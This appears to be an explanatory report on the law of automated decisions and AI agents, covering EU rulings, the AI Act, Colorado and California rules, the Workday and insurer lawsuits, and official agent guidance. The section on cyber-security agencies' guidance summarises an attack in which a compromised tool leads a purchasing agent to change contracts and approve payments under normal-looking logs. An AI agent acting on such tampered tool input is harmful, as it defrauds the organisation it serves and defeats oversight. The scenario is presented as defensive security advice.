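In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not have got a full explanation from either, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

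The ruling matters for AI agents because many of them recommend an action that a person then approves. If the person nearly always follows the recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation itself as the decision. But the court did not say how heavily the person must rely on the recommendation, and the case concerned a score from an outside agency, so applying the ruling to a company's own agent is an inference.

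Other authorities have dealt with nominal approval more directly. Under European data-protection regulators' guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases but could not show that their role was more than symbolic. A signature after 1.2 seconds, the average at Cigna, would be very unlikely to pass this test.

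People can also demand reasons for an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, after a phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract following an automated credit check. A company whose agent runs on a language model may find it difficult to give such an explanation. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not be a faithful account of why it acted.

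### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most systems for invoice processing, customer service and software development fall outside that category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

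Article 26 covers deployers, the companies that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they find a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

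A company can take on a provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's, without writing any software. Under Article 25, this happens if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose agent so that the system becomes high-risk, for instance by using it to rank job applicants.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It says the delay should give companies time to get the technical standards that turn the law into working procedures. Until the duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general rule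 on automated decisions about people.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so companies face different rules in different states. Two of the most important of these rules start to apply on 1 January 2027.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Companies must notify people before using it, explain its logic on request, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person. These rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

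The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is broader than California's rules. It applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" an important decision, which can include ranking, scoring or recommending. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads each one carefully before deciding. The recruiter's work takes the employer outside California's rules, but Colorado's law still applies if the score affected the outcome. Colorado's law also covers some data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

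The law replaces a stricter act that Colorado passed in 2024. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, along with a duty of reasonable care. Instead, a company must tell people that it uses such a system and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. People can then ask for "meaningful human review", but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable", which could become a large loophole.

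Whoever conducts that review must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to the system's answer. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would also require the explanations to be specific. A bank could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment as reasons for a refusal, but could not simply say that the refusal followed its internal policies.

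Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation. The starting date may be delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a pending legal challenge from x.AI, and Davis Polk says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

| Rule | What triggers it | The human's role | Applies from |
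|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Intervenes if the affected person asks | 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Oversees it and can override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces human decision-making | Often hears an appeal; real involvement avoids the rule | January 2027 |
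| Colorado's law | Output that materially influences an important decision | Reviews an adverse decision on request | January 2027, unless delayed |

### Suing the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be held responsible for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

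In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' legal agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the work of rejecting candidates to its tools. The developer of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants would not be the employer's agent, since the employer would still be doing the screening. The more of a decision a vendor's product makes, the more likely the vendor is to share responsibility for it.

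The case grew in May 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The court's reason was that Workday had allegedly applied one policy to all of them by using AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in July to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims.

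No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated, and these rulings decide only which claims Mobley may try to prove. The age claim relies on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing civil rights law on that theory. The order does not stop private lawsuits like Mobley's, and it makes them more important.

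### Insurers' own promises

Patients have sued health insurers over software that helps to refuse claims. In one case, families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut short older patients' stays in nursing facilities, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth says the program guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law displaced those claims. The judge let a claim for breach of contract proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

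Cigna customers have also sued over the system its doctors used to reject claims in batches. These cases suggest that a company can create a duty to have people make decisions just by telling customers that people make them. An insurer that automates a process should therefore check its old policy documents as well as the law.

Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Colorado's new law largely exempts health insurers from its notice and review duties, because it leaves most of their decisions to existing health-privacy and insurance rules.

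### Guidance written for agents

Most of these laws cover decisions about people's jobs, credit or care. Official guidance on agents also covers actions such as paying a supplier or changing a database, but it isn't binding.

Singapore's IMDA published the first version of its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and the current one in May. It states that the company deploying an agent remains accountable for its actions, even when other firms supply the model, the platform and the tools. IMDA advises the company to divide responsibility internally, so that leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts with outside suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. If a supplier won't accept suitable terms, the company should reconsider the deployment or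 restrict the agent's access.

IMDA considers continuous human supervision "impractical at scale". It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as payments, permanent deletions and final decisions in medicine or law. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default. IMDA also recommends that companies track how often reviewers override the agent, since a low rate may mean reviewers are approving everything.

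The override rate is hard to interpret alone because it depends on both how many invoices are flawed and how many of those the clerk catches. If 160 of 500 flagged invoices are flawed, a clerk who catches 90 per cent of them overrides the agent in 29 per cent of cases, and a clerk who catches half does so in 16 per cent. But the first clerk's rate would also fall to 16 per cent in a month when only 89 of the 500 were flawed. A company needs to plant known errors to tell whether a low rate comes from a careless clerk or from fewer flawed invoices.

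The cyber-security agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are more cautious. CISA (2026) released their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), in the United States on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says that a person should approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

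The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that manages purchasing and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. In another example, several agents share the work of approving a payment, and afterwards nobody can tell which one caused an error. To limit these risks, the agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, shared logs that the agents can't alter, and a written policy on who is legally accountable.

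Applied strictly, the advice would rule out much of what companies already do, including automated lending and insurance payments. It comes from security specialists who are mainly concerned with attackers and recommend putting containment ahead of efficiency. But if a company ignores it, lawyers may quote it in court as evidence of what reasonable care required.

### Dividing the loss

Up to three companies may share responsibility for an agent's bad decision: the developer of the model, the vendor that built it into a product, and the company that used the product. The injured person will usually pursue the company that used the product, which may, for example, have made them a promise or refused them a loan. That company can then try to recover some of any compensation it pays from the vendor, and the vendor can do the same with the model developer.

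Vendors' standard contracts make it difficult for customers to recover losses from the vendor when an agent makes a bad decision. Vendors commonly disclaim any guarantee that output is accurate, tell customers to check it, and cap their own liability at about a year's fees. If a manufacturer pays €60,000 a year for an invoice agent that overpays suppliers by €400,000, a cap of one year's fees leaves it at least €340,000 short unless the suppliers return the money, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Large AI developers offer to cover copyright claims against some customers, but they seldom promise to pay for an agent's bad decisions.

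Colorado's law limits companies' freedom to shift liability by contract in discrimination cases. Courts there will divide fault between the vendor and the customer. If a jury awards $1 million and finds the vendor 30 per cent at fault, the vendor's share is $300,000. The law voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. However, a vendor is not liable if the customer used the product in a way the vendor neither intended nor advertised, so product descriptions will matter a great deal in these disputes.

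Responsibility also depends on information, which the vendor may not have. An employer, for example, can't properly explain a rejection unless someone tells it the model's known weaknesses. Colorado's draft rules would require companies that build products on another company's language model to obtain the developer's documentation, as far as they reasonably can, and pass it on to their customers.

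The EU is making vendors more liable for physical harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a manufacturer that has overpaid an invoice, or an applicant who has only missed out on a job. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

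In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. That cover is mainly for injury and property damage, so an agent's wrong payment would more often fall under a policy for professional errors or cyber incidents. Older versions of those policies may not make clear whether they cover a mistake by software that nobody hacked.

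Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake. Some specialists nonetheless offer cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, ties cover to tests against its own standard. If such cover spreads, insurers could end up deciding how much authority many companies give their agents.

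### Approval or the power to intervene

Regulators disagree about whether a person must approve an agent's action beforehand or need only be able to stop or reverse it. California's health-care law requires a person to make the decision, and the cyber-security agencies want prior approval for every high-impact action. The AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, while Colorado offers a review afterwards.

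Opponents of mandatory human approval argue that people who must approve many decisions tend to stop checking them carefully. They also cite Green's warning that human review can make an unreliable system look safe. Supporters reply that a right of appeal corrects few mistakes if, as Cigna expected, only 5 per cent of patients use it.

Having doctors review refusals can correct many more mistakes than relying on appeals alone. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 5 per cent of the wrongly refused patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer corrects 250 mistakes. If doctors first spend five minutes on each refusal and catch half of the mistakes, the reviews and later appeals together correct about 2,600. The reviews take 8,300 hours, or roughly three and a half hours of a doctor's time for each extra correction. Spending that much time would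 be reasonable for a cancer scan but not for a €20 blood test.

Prior approval therefore makes most sense where a mistake is serious, hard to reverse and likely to fall on somebody who won't challenge it. Elsewhere, limits on the agent and an appeals process that works probably protect people better than human approval of every case. Either way, the rule has to define what counts as a review, or signing off batches of unread cases, as at Cigna, would satisfy it.

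Lemonade's compromise, which lets software approve claims but not refuse them, is harder to use in hiring because choosing one applicant means refusing others. If an employer received 1,000 applications for ten jobs, a person would have to review 990 refusals. At five minutes each, that would take more than 80 hours and remove much of the reason for using the software.
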